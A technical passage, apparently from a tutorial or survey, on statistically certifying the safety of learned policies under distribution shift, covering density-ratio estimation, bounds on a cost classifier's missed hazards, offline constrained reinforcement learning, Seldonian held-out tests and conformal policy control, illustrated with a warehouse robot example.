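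$$M(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,\mathbf{1}_Z]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w(s_i,a_i)\,c_i\,(1-\hat c_i).$$

The weighted average counts each known miss $\hat w$ times. Unlike the bounds, it takes into account where the misses are. Policy Two visits the wrap as often as the training data do, so its ratio there is 1 and the weighted average is close to the true value of 0.001. The maximum-ratio bound for the same policy is 0.10.

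### Training a discriminator

A discriminator is a classifier that predicts which of two sources an example came from. Here it separates logged pairs from pairs that the new policy visits, so the developer must run that policy in a simulator or a learned model of the environment.

1. Run the new policy, stop after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, and keep the last pair of each run. These pairs follow $d^\pi$.
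2. Draw equally many logged pairs. They need no safety labels.
3. Train a classifier to output the probability $p$ that a pair came from the new policy.
4. Set $\hat w=p/(1-p)$.

In an equal mixture, the correct probability is $p=d^\pi/(d^\pi+\mu)$. Solving for the ratio $d^\pi/\mu$ gives the formula in the last step. For Policy One, $p$ is 0.484 on open floor, 0.167 on visible spills, 0.5 at the loading dock and 0.990 on wrap.

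*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) fits the logarithm of the ratio with a neural network, clips it to a fixed range and exponentiates it. The ratio is estimated on data separate from the labelled examples it reweights, since it could otherwise fit chance patterns in those examples.

Where the ratio is high, a small change in the discriminator's output changes the estimated ratio a lot. If the discriminator outputs 0.98 on wrap instead of 0.99, the estimated ratio falls from about 100 to 49, and the estimated missed-hazard rate halves.

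Errors in the simulator also carry over into the estimated ratio. If the simulated robot spends only 2% of its time on wrap, even a perfect discriminator gives a ratio of 20 and a missed-hazard rate of 0.02. A discriminator can also pick up irrelevant differences, such as logged images coming from a real camera and new ones from a renderer. It then classifies every logged image as logged, gives them all weights near zero, and makes the missed-hazard rate look negligible. Running the old policy in the same simulator to produce the comparison data avoids this problem.

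### Solving the flow equation

*DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) estimates the ratio without running the new policy. The method uses logged transitions $(s,a,s')$, a sample of starting states, and the new policy's action probabilities. The policies that produced the log can be unknown.

1. Choose an objective whose minimiser is the density ratio: $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_\mu[x^2]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x]$. A single pair contributes $\tfrac12\mu x^2-d^\pi x$, which is lowest at $x=d^\pi/\mu$.
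2. Remove the average over $d^\pi$, which the log cannot supply. To do so, write $x(s,a)=\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]$, where $a'$ is the new policy's action in the next state. Along a discounted run, each subtracted term cancels the next step's $\nu$, so only the first remains and $\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)]$.
3. Minimise over the function $\nu$:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]\big)^2\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)].$$

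4. Deal with the average inside the square. The log usually contains one next state per pair, and squaring a difference based on one random next state gives a biased result. Since $\tfrac12x^2=\max_\zeta\,(x\zeta-\tfrac12\zeta^2)$, a second function $\zeta$ can replace the square. Training then minimises over $\nu$ and maximises over $\zeta$, and at the solution $\zeta$ equals $w$.

In the room with the one-way door, suppose the old policy went through the door once in 10,000 steps and the new one would do so once in 100. With $\gamma=0.99$, the balance equation gives the share of time spent beyond the door as 0.0098 for the old policy and 0.4975 for the new one, so the ratio there is about 51. The developer can calculate this from the logged facts that the door leads to the other side and that nothing comes back. If the old policy had never used the door, the log would contain no such facts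 and the ratio would be infinite. Nachum and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the ratio has a finite upper limit.

This method replaces the simulator error with errors in solving the equation. The networks for $\nu$ and $\zeta$ may be too simple, the log is finite, and training may stop short of the solution. If the estimated visits $\hat w\mu$ violate the balance equation by a total of $\delta$ over all pairs, the horizon factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ magnifies the error, and the estimate can differ from $d^\pi$ by up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, an imbalance of 0.0001 allows an error of 0.01, half the safety budget, in the missed-hazard rate.

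### The errors that enter the bound

Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, separate the error of a weighted estimate into a bias from the wrong ratio and a sampling error from the finite number of labels. For missed hazards, the bias is $\mathbb{E}_\mu[(w-\hat w)\mathbf{1}_Z]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt m$, where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of $\hat w$ under $\mu$. Therefore

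$$M(\pi)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w_i\,c_i(1-\hat c_i)\;+\;\varepsilon\sqrt m\;+\;\text{sampling error}\;+\;\mathrm{TV}(d^\pi,d^{\mathrm{sim}}).$$

The last term applies only if the discriminator was trained on simulated visits $d^{\mathrm{sim}}$. In that case, $\varepsilon$ measures the error relative to $d^{\mathrm{sim}}/\mu$. A confidence interval covers the sampling error. More labels do not reduce the other two terms.

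To keep the ratio bias below 0.005 in the warehouse, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.16. Policy One's true ratio has a root-mean-square value of 3.29, so the estimate must be accurate to about 5%.

The developer cannot measure $\varepsilon$ directly, but can check some consequences of a correct ratio. The ratio's average over the log must be 1, and the reweighted average of $\hat c$ must match the predicted violation rate measured by running the policy. Enabe and Provasi build conditions of this kind into training as hard constraints. An estimator can pass both checks and still be wrong. Suppose it swapped the ratios of the wrap and the loading dock under Policy One. Both states have the same share of the log and $\hat c=0$, so neither average would change, but the estimated missed-hazard rate would be 0.001 instead of 0.10.

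The assumption that labels depend only on the input still matters too. In one case in Enabe and Provasi's experiments on real data, their guarantee covered the true error less often than promised. Coverage across the data splits varied with how far the labels themselves had shifted.

### What 10,000 labels are worth

Even with the exact ratio, large weights make the estimate noisy. The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size,

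$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\;\approx\;\frac{n}{S},$$

where $S$ is the second moment of the ratio. For Policy One, $S=10.84$, so 10,000 labels have an effective size of about 920. The sample contains about 10 pieces of wrap, each with weight 100. The expected estimate is therefore $100\times10/10{,}000=0.10$, with a standard error of 0.03.

The effective sample size of 920 is too optimistic for this purpose. If people labelled 920 states drawn directly from Policy One, the standard error would be 0.01. A standard error of 0.03 corresponds to only about 90 direct labels. The effective sample size averages over all the data, but the precision of this estimate depends almost entirely on the 10 pieces of wrap.

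A sample of 1,000 labels has a 37% chance of containing no wrap, in which case the estimate is zero. One piece of wrap gives an estimate of 0.10 and two give 0.20, with no possible values in between. When the sample contains no wrap, its effective size is about 970 out of 1,000 because all the large weights are missing, so this diagnostic looks best when the estimate is most misleading. The average weight is a better warning sign because it falls to about 0.90. The missing 0.10 is the share of time that Policy One spends in states absent from the sample.

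### Clipping large weights

Clipping, a common remedy for noisy weights, replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold. Clipping at 10 lowers the weight of wrap from 100 to 10 and the expected estimate from 0.10 to 0.01. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.003 and the effective sample size rises to about 8,800. Adding the clipped estimate to the predicted rate of 0.01 gives an estimated violation rate of 0.02. Policy One would barely pass the safety test, although its true violation rate is 0.11.

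The developer can correct for clipping and keep the lower noise. Unclipped weights average 1 and the clipped weights average 0.91, so clipping can have removed at most 0.09 from the missed-hazard rate. Adding this to the clipped estimate gives a valid upper limit of $0.01+0.09=0.10$, before sampling error. This limit is the mixed bound of Siry and colleagues with $\lambda=10$, and it requires accurate weights only below the threshold. Rescaling the clipped weights to average 1, as some software does, hides the missing 0.09 and raises the estimate only to 0.011.

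### Ratios without an upper limit

Older theory for ratio estimators mostly assumes that the ratio is bounded. Recent papers relax this assumption but need other assumptions, especially about how often very large ratios occur. In the table, $\beta$ and $\iota$ measure smoothness, $D$ is the number of input dimensions, and $D'$ is the number after compression. The rates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

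| | Assumption about the ratio | Other main assumption | Error with $n$ unlabelled samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Tail no heavier than exponential | Smooth, with at most polynomial growth | $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+D)}$ |
| Liu and colleagues | Finite moment of order $k>2$ | Smooth relative ratio | $n^{-(1-4/k)\,\iota/(2\iota+1)}$ |
| Jiao and colleagues | Bounded above and away from zero | Compression keeps all information about the label | $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+D')}$ |

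Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, analyse neural networks trained with either the least-squares objective from the first step of DualDICE or a logistic loss. The convergence rate depends heavily on dimension. With $\beta=2$, halving the root-mean-square error takes 128 times the data in 10 dimensions and about $4.5\times10^{15}$ times in 100. For the logistic loss, the theorem also requires that the new policy visit essentially every kind of state in the log and that very small ratios be rare. A policy that never enters a spill violates this condition, so the least-squares version is better suited to safety applications.

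They also show that, with these light tails, the error of a model trained only on source data grows by little more than a logarithmic factor on the target. A similar inequality holds for a fixed cost classifier. If $\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^{w/\theta}]\le2$ for some number $\theta$, then Jensen's inequality gives

$$M(\pi)\;\le\;\theta\,m\ln(2/m).$$

For Policy One, the smallest such $\theta$ is 14.6 and the bound is 0.111, close to the true 0.10. But $\theta$ is hard to justify because it depends on ratios so rare that the log may not contain them.

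Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, first estimate a relative ratio, which compares the new distribution with a mixture of new and old. With an equal mixture, this ratio equals $2w/(1+w)$ and can't exceed 2. They then truncate the estimate and convert it to $w$. Because the relative ratio is twice the discriminator's probability $p$, converting it to $w$ is as sensitive to error as converting $p$, and an error of 1% on wrap still halves the result.

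The guarantee holds with high probability, not only on average, but the rate in the table is positive only if the ratio has finite moments above order 4. In the earlier example of motor commands with 1.5 times the old variance, the ratio has finite moments only below order 3, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement with more data. Even with all moments finite and $\iota=\tfrac12$, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Under these conditions, matching the accuracy available with a known ratio in the paper's regression problem requires a number of unlabelled examples that is roughly the square of the number of labelled ones, or about 100 million for 10,000 labels.

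Jiao and colleagues reduce the dimension by learning a compressed representation from the labels. Their rate describes how much the ratio estimate adds to the final predictor's error. With $\beta=2$, compressing 100 dimensions to 5 improves the exponent from 0.02 to 0.22. But the result assumes that the representation keeps everything relevant to the label, and this assumption fails if compression merges wrap with open floor.

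### Learning a policy from the log alone

So far the developer had a policy and wanted its ratio. In offline constrained reinforcement learning, an algorithm chooses the policy itself from a fixed log, without running any candidate. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, turn the flow equation into a method for this. They treat the ratio as the quantity to optimise, and maximise reward minus $\alpha$ times a divergence from the log, subject to the flow equation and the cost budget. If the divergence is half of chi-squared, the best ratio for a pair is

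$$w=\max\{0,\;1+e/\alpha\},\qquad e=r-\lambda c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s),$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of violating the budget and $e$ measures how much better the pair is than the average choice in that state. Every term comes from the log.

Lee and colleagues found that enforcing the budget on the plain cost estimate can lead to severe violations in the real environment. Meeting a budget depends on the actual value of the cost, whereas errors in estimated reward may do little harm if they don't change the ranking of actions. Lee and colleagues therefore constrain an upper estimate of the cost, which they compute by reweighting the logged transitions to make the cost as high as possible within a set KL divergence. This guards against some sampling error, but it can't account for wrap if the log contains none.

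*Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that recent DICE variants solve a different optimisation problem and therefore fail at cost estimation, and proposes a correction. A density ratio from such a variant may help train a good policy but be unusable for weighting missed hazards.

### Which policies the log must cover

The concentrability coefficient is an upper limit on the density ratio, for one policy or for a whole class. In the warehouse example, a class that includes the policy of parking the robot on the wrap has a coefficient of 1,000. The earlier policy that only avoids most of the spills has a coefficient of 1.04. A guarantee that needs coverage of only one good policy can therefore require far less data.

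Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, need coverage of every candidate policy, though they limit the root-mean-square ratio instead of the maximum. Their algorithm is a repeated game on

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(\hat V(\pi)-b\big),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the average reward, scaled between 0 and 1, and the predicted violation rate plays the part of the cost. One player changes the policy to raise $L$, and the other changes the price $\lambda$ to lower it. If neither could have done much better with a fixed choice, their average play is close to a saddle point, where neither gains more than a small amount $\xi$ by deviating.

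A near saddle point limits the violation if the Lagrange multiplier can grow large enough. Suppose some policy stays below the budget by a margin $\varphi$ (Slater's condition). Exceeding the budget by $v$ can then raise the best achievable reward by at most $v/\varphi$. If the multiplier can go up to $1+1/\varphi$, the penalty exceeds this gain by at least $v$, so $v$ can't exceed $\xi$ at a near saddle point. In the warehouse, a policy with no predicted violations has a margin of 0.02, so the multiplier must be able to reach 51.

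To update the Lagrange multiplier, the algorithm has to estimate the cost of each policy it tries, including poor ones that the log may not cover. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) avoids the need for full coverage when rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) extends the result to general function classes by optimising over density ratios and policies together. This method needs the log to cover only one optimal policy, with coefficient $C^*$, but its class of value functions must be able to represent the future rewards and costs of every candidate policy. Ko and colleagues show that, under a weaker condition, a saddle point can correspond to a policy that isn't optimal.

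Stated for costs, their guarantee is that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the returned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\hat V(\hat\pi)\le b+\varepsilon_n,\qquad \varepsilon_n\approx C^*\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the product of the numbers of candidate ratios, policies and value functions. If the logarithm and the hidden constants are set to 1, an $\varepsilon_n$ of 0.01 takes about 11,000 transitions at $C^*=1.04$ and 100 million at $C^*=100$. Hong and colleagues point out that aiming for a stricter budget can remove the remaining violation.

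Ko and colleagues compared their algorithm with seven other methods on eight simulated control tasks. Only their algorithm kept its average cost within the limit on every task. COptiDICE averaged 2.55 times the limit. The new algorithm stayed within the limit on some tasks by achieving little. On two tasks with the four-legged robot, it had no measurable cost, but its normalised rewards were 0.03 and 0.00.

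### When the logged cost is a prediction

These theorems assume that the costs in the log are true. Hong and colleagues state explicitly that the learner knows the cost function and lacks only the transition probabilities. If a classifier supplies the costs, the guarantee covers the predicted violation rate, and the classifier's misses add a further term:

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;b+\varepsilon_n+M(\hat\pi).$$

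More transitions reduce $\varepsilon_n$ but not $M(\hat\pi)$, so the algorithm could return Policy One even with unlimited data. The developer would have to set the algorithm's budget to 0.005 to keep the true rate below 0.02 with $\varepsilon_n=0.005$ and a missed-hazard rate of at most 0.01.

The developer has to estimate the density ratio of the returned policy $\hat\pi$ after training. The coefficient $C^*$ cannot be used to bound $M(\hat\pi)$, because it describes an optimal policy and the theorem gives no such bound for $\hat\pi$.

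## Certifying a policy after it has been optimised

After training, a developer can calculate the returned policy's missed-hazard rate by reweighting the labelled log with an estimate of the policy's density ratio. The result will tend to be too low if the training algorithm used the same labels to choose that policy, because a search for low estimated risk favours candidates whose risk was underestimated by chance.

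### Why the chosen policy looks safer than it is

Suppose the warehouse has ten aisles with equal amounts of wrap, so the wrap in any one aisle makes up 0.0001 of the training distribution. Each of ten candidate policies spends a tenth of its time on the wrap in a different aisle. Each has a missed-hazard rate of 0.10 and a density ratio of 1,000 on the wrap it visits.

A log of 10,000 labels contains one piece of wrap per aisle on average, and each piece adds 0.10 to the estimate for the policy that visits that aisle, so every estimate is correct on average. But the log has a 37% chance of containing no wrap from a particular aisle, and a 99% chance of containing none from at least one of the ten. A developer who picks the candidate with the lowest estimate will therefore almost always pick one with an estimate of zero, although its true rate is 0.10.

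In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) relate this effect to the optimiser's curse in decision theory. The option with the best estimate is usually worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. They add that the problem compounds over several rounds, because aggressive optimisation moves the policy into regions far from the data, where the estimates are worse and leave more error to exploit.

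Computing a confidence limit for each candidate does not solve the problem. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) considers an algorithm that may return any solution that looks safe on its data. If each check is wrong with probability $\delta$, the algorithm can return an unsafe solution with probability up to $\delta$ times the number of candidates. With $\delta=0.05$, this bound is 50% for ten candidates and 100% for twenty, so with twenty it guarantees nothing.

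Worst-case bounds such as $M(\pi)\le C(\pi)\,m$ avoid this selection bias. The missed-hazard rate $m$ under the training distribution is the same for every policy, so one upper limit on $m$ works for all of them, provided the density ratios are correct. With ten misses in 10,000 labels, $m$ is at most 0.0017 at 95% confidence. For the ten candidates above, this gives a bound of 1.7, which is valid but too loose to be useful. Selection bias arises when an estimate also depends on where in the log the misses lie.

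### A bound for all candidates at once

One remedy is to compute limits that hold for every candidate simultaneously, however the algorithm chooses among them. The simplest way is to test each of $K$ candidates at error probability $\delta/K$. The number of labels required by standard bounds then grows with $\ln(K/\delta)$. At $\delta=0.05$, this logarithm is 3.0 for one policy, 5.3 for ten and 16.8 for a million, so testing a million candidates takes fewer than six times as many labels as testing one.

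Neural networks have too many possible settings for this approach. A network with a million 32-bit weights has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million, so the developer would need about seven million times as many labels as for a single policy. More refined bounds replace the count with a measure of how flexible the class of policies is, but the error still grows with that measure. Jin and Egami (2026) make this point in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* about the usual methods for learning whom to treat in medicine and public policy.

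Jin and Egami avoid this drawback for one-off decisions. For each new person, their method tests the hypothesis that treatment would do harm, and treats only if the p-value is at most $\alpha$. With data from a randomised experiment, the probability of treating someone the treatment would harm is at most $\alpha$, even if the model of outcomes is poor. The guarantee assumes that the new person comes from the same population as the data. A robot's states do not meet this condition, because its earlier choices affect its later states.

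### A held-out test

The other remedy is to withhold some labels from the training algorithm until it has finished. These labels are an independent sample relative to the finished policy, so a single-policy bound computed from them is valid no matter how many candidates the algorithm tried.

Thomas and colleagues built a general framework around such a test and called it Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Their constraint applies to the algorithm:

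$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures how far that policy exceeds the permitted level of harm. In the warehouse example, $g$ would be $V(\pi)-b$. The probability is over draws of the data, because a particular policy is either within the budget or not. The algorithm returns an unsafe policy in at most a fraction $\delta$ of draws.

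Their algorithms have three stages.

1. Split the data. In an example that predicts students' grades, 20% go to choosing a candidate and 80% to testing it.
2. Choose the candidate that performs best among those expected to pass the test. The forecast uses a wider safety margin than the test itself, because a candidate that barely passes on the data that chose it will often fail on new data.
3. Compute an upper confidence limit on $g$ from the untouched data. Return the candidate if the limit is at most zero, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

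The last outcome is acceptable only if there is an existing policy to fall back on. Thomas and colleagues tested the Seldonian algorithm on insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, with the constraint that a new policy must not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. Across 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a policy that violated this constraint, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised such episodes.

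If developers retrain a policy that failed and test it again on the same data, the data are no longer independent of the policy. Across twenty tests of unsafe policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass is 64%. Developers can split $\delta$ across a planned number of attempts or collect fresh labels for each attempt.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, try to reuse labelled test data during training. To compensate, they count a test example against the classifier whenever changing the network's output by a small margin would alter the example's classification. Their theorem requires this margin to be large enough and the test data to be close to the inputs in deployment. The shift in inputs caused by the new policy undermines the second condition, so the developer would need test data collected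 by running that policy.

### How many labels the test needs

Labels from the new policy's own visits make the calculation simple. If the missed-hazard rate is $p$, the probability of finding no miss in $n$ independent visits is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If people check $n$ visits and find no missed hazard, the missed-hazard rate is below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. A predicted rate of 0.01 and a budget of 0.02 allow a missed-hazard rate of up to 0.01, and confirming that bound takes 299 visits with no missed hazard. Of these, people need to inspect only the visits that the classifier passed, since a flagged state cannot be a missed hazard. The visits should come from separate runs, because 299 consecutive camera frames may show the same piece of wrap or the same stretch of clean floor.

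Policy One has practically no chance of passing this test. Policy Two, with a rate of 0.001, passes 74% of the time. A test that allows one miss needs 473 visits for the same confidence, and Policy Two passes it 92% of the time. The developer has to choose between the two tests before sampling. If the developer instead starts with 299 visits and extends the sample to 473 after finding one miss, a policy with a rate of 0.01 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

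This test requires running an untested policy, perhaps in a closed-off aisle. The alternative is to reweight held-out labels from the old log, where each miss counts $w$ times. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper limit from the range $R$ of the weighted values:

$$M(\pi)\le \hat M+R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat M$ is the weighted estimate. For Policy One, a weighted value is 0 or 100, so $R=100$. With 10,000 labels and $\delta=0.05$, the added margin is 1.22, which makes the limit vacuous. Bringing the margin down to 0.01 would take about 150 million labels.

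Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst variance possible within the range, half the values at 0 and half at 100. In the log, only one value in a thousand is 100. An empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance $s^2$ instead:

$$M(\pi)\le \hat M+\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

With ten pieces of wrap among the 10,000 labels, the estimate is 0.10 and each of the other two terms is 0.086, so the upper limit is about 0.27. The developer would need about 900,000 labels to reduce the margin to 0.01.

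The table compares upper limits computed from such a log, assuming that the density ratios are exact. The Student's t limit is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors.

| | Policy One | Policy Two |
|---|---|---|
| True missed-hazard rate | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Hoeffding | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.27 | 0.088 |
| Maximum ratio times upper limit on $m$ | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Student's t | 0.15 | 0.0015 |

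For Policy One, the plain worst-case bound is smaller than the empirical Bernstein bound, because counting ten misses among 10,000 labels estimates $m$ efficiently. For Policy Two, the Bernstein bound is still almost nine times what the budget allows. Nearly all of it comes from the range term, because a miss at the loading dock, where the ratio is 100, would count 100 times. The 10,000 old labels therefore cannot certify Policy Two, even though it is safe and 473 new labels would certify it 92% of the time.

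Student's t looks far better than the other methods, but it assumes that the average is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. The approximation is poor when misses are rare and have large weights. With 1,000 labels, 37% of logs contain no wrap. Their sample variance is zero, so the t-test gives an upper limit of zero. The error probability for Policy One is therefore 37% rather than the nominal 5%. The Bernstein bound for such a log is 0.86, which is valid but uninformative.

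### A safety test scored by the cost model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the Seldonian split to language models. Candidate selection maximises a learned helpfulness score while keeping the average learned cost, plus an inflated margin, below a threshold. In the safety test, the finished language model answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores each answer, and a t-test gives an upper limit on the average cost score. The algorithm returns the language model if this limit is within the threshold.

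The test uses no human labels, so it certifies predicted cost, not true violations. If the cost model misses a type of harmful answer, adding test prompts will make the developer more confident in an estimate that still leaves out those violations.

The zero threshold also has less meaning here than in the method of Dai and colleagues. Their cost model had an extra training term that pushed the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. The later method drops this term and trains only on which of two responses to the same prompt is more harmful. Adding a constant to all the scores would leave that objective unchanged but could turn a pass into a fail, so an average below zero does not by itself imply that most responses are harmless.

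In 30 trials with a permitted failure probability of 0.1, the algorithm never returned a model that failed its criterion. By the rule above, this puts the failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, just within the permitted 10%. But the trials resampled the same data, and they again used the cost model to define failure. As an outside check, GPT-4 compared answers to 100 other prompts. It judged the new method's answers more harmless than those of a model trained by the Dai method in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, which favours the new method but doesn't give a violation rate.

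In principle, a simple fix is to have people label the held-out responses that the cost model passes. If they find no harmful response among 299 drawn at random, the missed-hazard rate is below 0.01 at 95% confidence, as long as deployment prompts resemble the test prompts.

### Conformal policy control

A safety test can only accept or reject a finished policy. Prinster and colleagues instead use labelled data to decide how much of an optimised policy's behaviour to allow. They start from a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose average loss is known to be at most $\alpha$, and an optimised policy $\pi_t$ whose safety is unknown. In each round the agent receives a context $x$, such as a question, and chooses an action $a$, such as an answer. The controlled policy limits how much more likely than under $\pi_0$ an action may become:

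$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big\{\pi_t(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big\}.$$

The result is the safe policy when $\beta$ is so small that the cap applies to every action, and the optimised policy when $\beta$ is so large that the cap never applies.

To choose $\beta$, the method reweights labelled data from the safe policy. Let $\ell_i$ be the true loss of example $i$, at most $B$, and let $w_i$ be the ratio of $\pi^{(\beta)}$ to $\pi_0$ for its action. The next action is still unknown, so the method assigns it the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. A value of $\beta$ is acceptable if

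$$\tilde w_{\max}B+\sum_i\tilde w_i\,\ell_i\;\le\;\alpha,$$

where the tildes mean that the weights, including the one for the next action, are rescaled to sum to 1. The search begins at the smallest $\beta$, increases it step by step, and stops before the first value that violates the inequality.

The direction of the search matters because the estimated risk can rise and fall as $\beta$ grows. Standard conformal risk control, which this method extends, starts at the most aggressive setting and stops at the first acceptable one. It relies on risk falling steadily as the settings become more cautious. Otherwise, the search could stop at an aggressive setting whose estimate happens to dip below $\alpha$. A search from the cautious end reaches that setting only if every more cautious setting has also passed.

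A version of the warehouse with single trips shows the procedure at work. Suppose a dispatcher sends the robot to one of the four kinds of state, and no trip influences the next. Policy Two is the safe policy, with a true violation rate of 0.011, Policy One is the optimised policy, and $\alpha$ is the budget of 0.02. The two policies send the robot to open floor and visible spills equally often, but Policy One chooses the wrap 100 times as often. For $\beta$ between 1 and 100, the controlled policy's true violation rate is

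$$\frac{0.01+0.001\beta}{0.9+0.001\beta},$$

which reaches 0.02 at $\beta\approx8.2$. If the calibration labels contain each kind of state in its expected proportion, the search stops at 4.1 with 1,000 labels and at 7.4 with 10,000. The true rates are then 0.016 and 0.019.

To run the controlled policy, the dispatcher draws a destination from Policy One and accepts it with probability $\min\{1,\beta\pi_0/\pi_t\}$, drawing again after a rejection. At $\beta=7.4$, the dispatcher rejects about 93% of proposed trips to the wrap and accepts every other proposed trip. Neither policy needs retraining, and a developer can change $\alpha$ later by repeating the search.

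The calibration labels have to be true. If they came from the cost classifier, trips to the wrap would be labelled safe. With 10,000 such labels, the estimated risk would be 0.0198 even at $\beta=100$, so the search would return Policy One unchanged, although its true violation rate is 0.11.

The theorem for exact weights states that the expected loss of the controlled policy is at most

$$\alpha+\max\{\alpha,\,B-\alpha\}\,\varepsilon,$$

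where $\varepsilon$ measures stability: the average relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one calibration example replaces another. Prinster and colleagues explain the reasoning for a simpler version in which the setting controls the loss instead of the policy. Imagine a search that also knows the loss on the next example. Any fixed setting at least as cautious as its choice keeps the average loss within $\alpha$. The real search assumes the worst loss for that example, so it is always at least as cautious. But its choice is not fixed, since it depends on which examples ended up in the calibration set, and the $\varepsilon$ term covers this dependence. In policy control the effect is limited because changing $\beta$ by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%.

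For small budgets, the stability term can be as large as the budget. With $\alpha=0.02$, $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem allows an expected loss of 0.0298. In the single-trip warehouse with 1,000 labels, replacing the only example of wrap with one of open floor raises the chosen $\beta$ from 4.1 to 8.2. Most replacements swap one harmless example for another and change little, so the average effect is small, but a developer would still have to estimate $\varepsilon$ before quoting a bound.

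Practice also departs from the theorem when several rounds of policies have produced the data. The exact weights then involve every possible ordering of the examples, which takes too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues treat the earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples.

The most demanding experiment is a synthetic version of protein design. A small language model proposes sequences of 32 symbols, many of which are infeasible, and each round of training uses feedback on earlier proposals. The share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80% without control, but followed the chosen limit when control was applied. Limits above 0.6 gave slightly better final designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials on infeasible sequences.

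In a second experiment, a program chose which examples to label on three regression datasets. The method held violations at the target of 0.2, and the predictions were sometimes more accurate than without control. In a third experiment, on a two-dimensional optimisation problem with a target of 0.4, the method stayed below the target at all three settings tried, while a standard constrained optimiser exceeded the target at each. The method evidently works at these levels, but all the targets are at least ten times the warehouse budget, so the experiments provide little evidence about rare hazards, where a handful of labels determines the result.

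The guarantee also assumes that contexts always come from the same distribution, so it covers a shift in actions but not the shift in visited states that a robot's actions cause. Even if the ratio were capped at 7.4 at each step, the ratio for a long run could become very large because the step ratios multiply. A developer could treat an entire run as one action, but would then need a reliable simulator to reject unsuitable runs before the robot executes them. The method is better suited to a language model that gives single answers, since an answer can be discarded before anyone sees it.

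Finally, the theorem's guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Suppose one developer in ten draws an unlucky set and deploys a policy with a violation rate of 0.11, while the other nine deploy policies with a rate of 0.01. The average is 0.02, which meets the guarantee. A Seldonian test with $\delta=0.05$ would rule out this pattern, because it limits how often an over-budget policy passes. It doesn't limit how far such a policy exceeds the budget, and it usually needs more data.

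### Certifying the training data instead

One can also certify the data before any policy exists. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, select safe runs from a fixed log and train a policy to imitate them. They first train a network on pairs of short clips, labelled by which clip is safer, and use it to score whole runs. They must then set the minimum score a run needs to enter the training set.

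This threshold is set using 200 randomly chosen runs, each labelled as over or within the cost budget. At most a share $\alpha=0.25$ of the selected runs may be over budget, with an error probability of $\delta=0.1$. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold, which keeps the top 15% of runs, and relaxes it step by step until a statistical test fails to confirm that the requirement is met. If even the strictest threshold fails, the procedure issues no certificate and falls back on a conservative selection.

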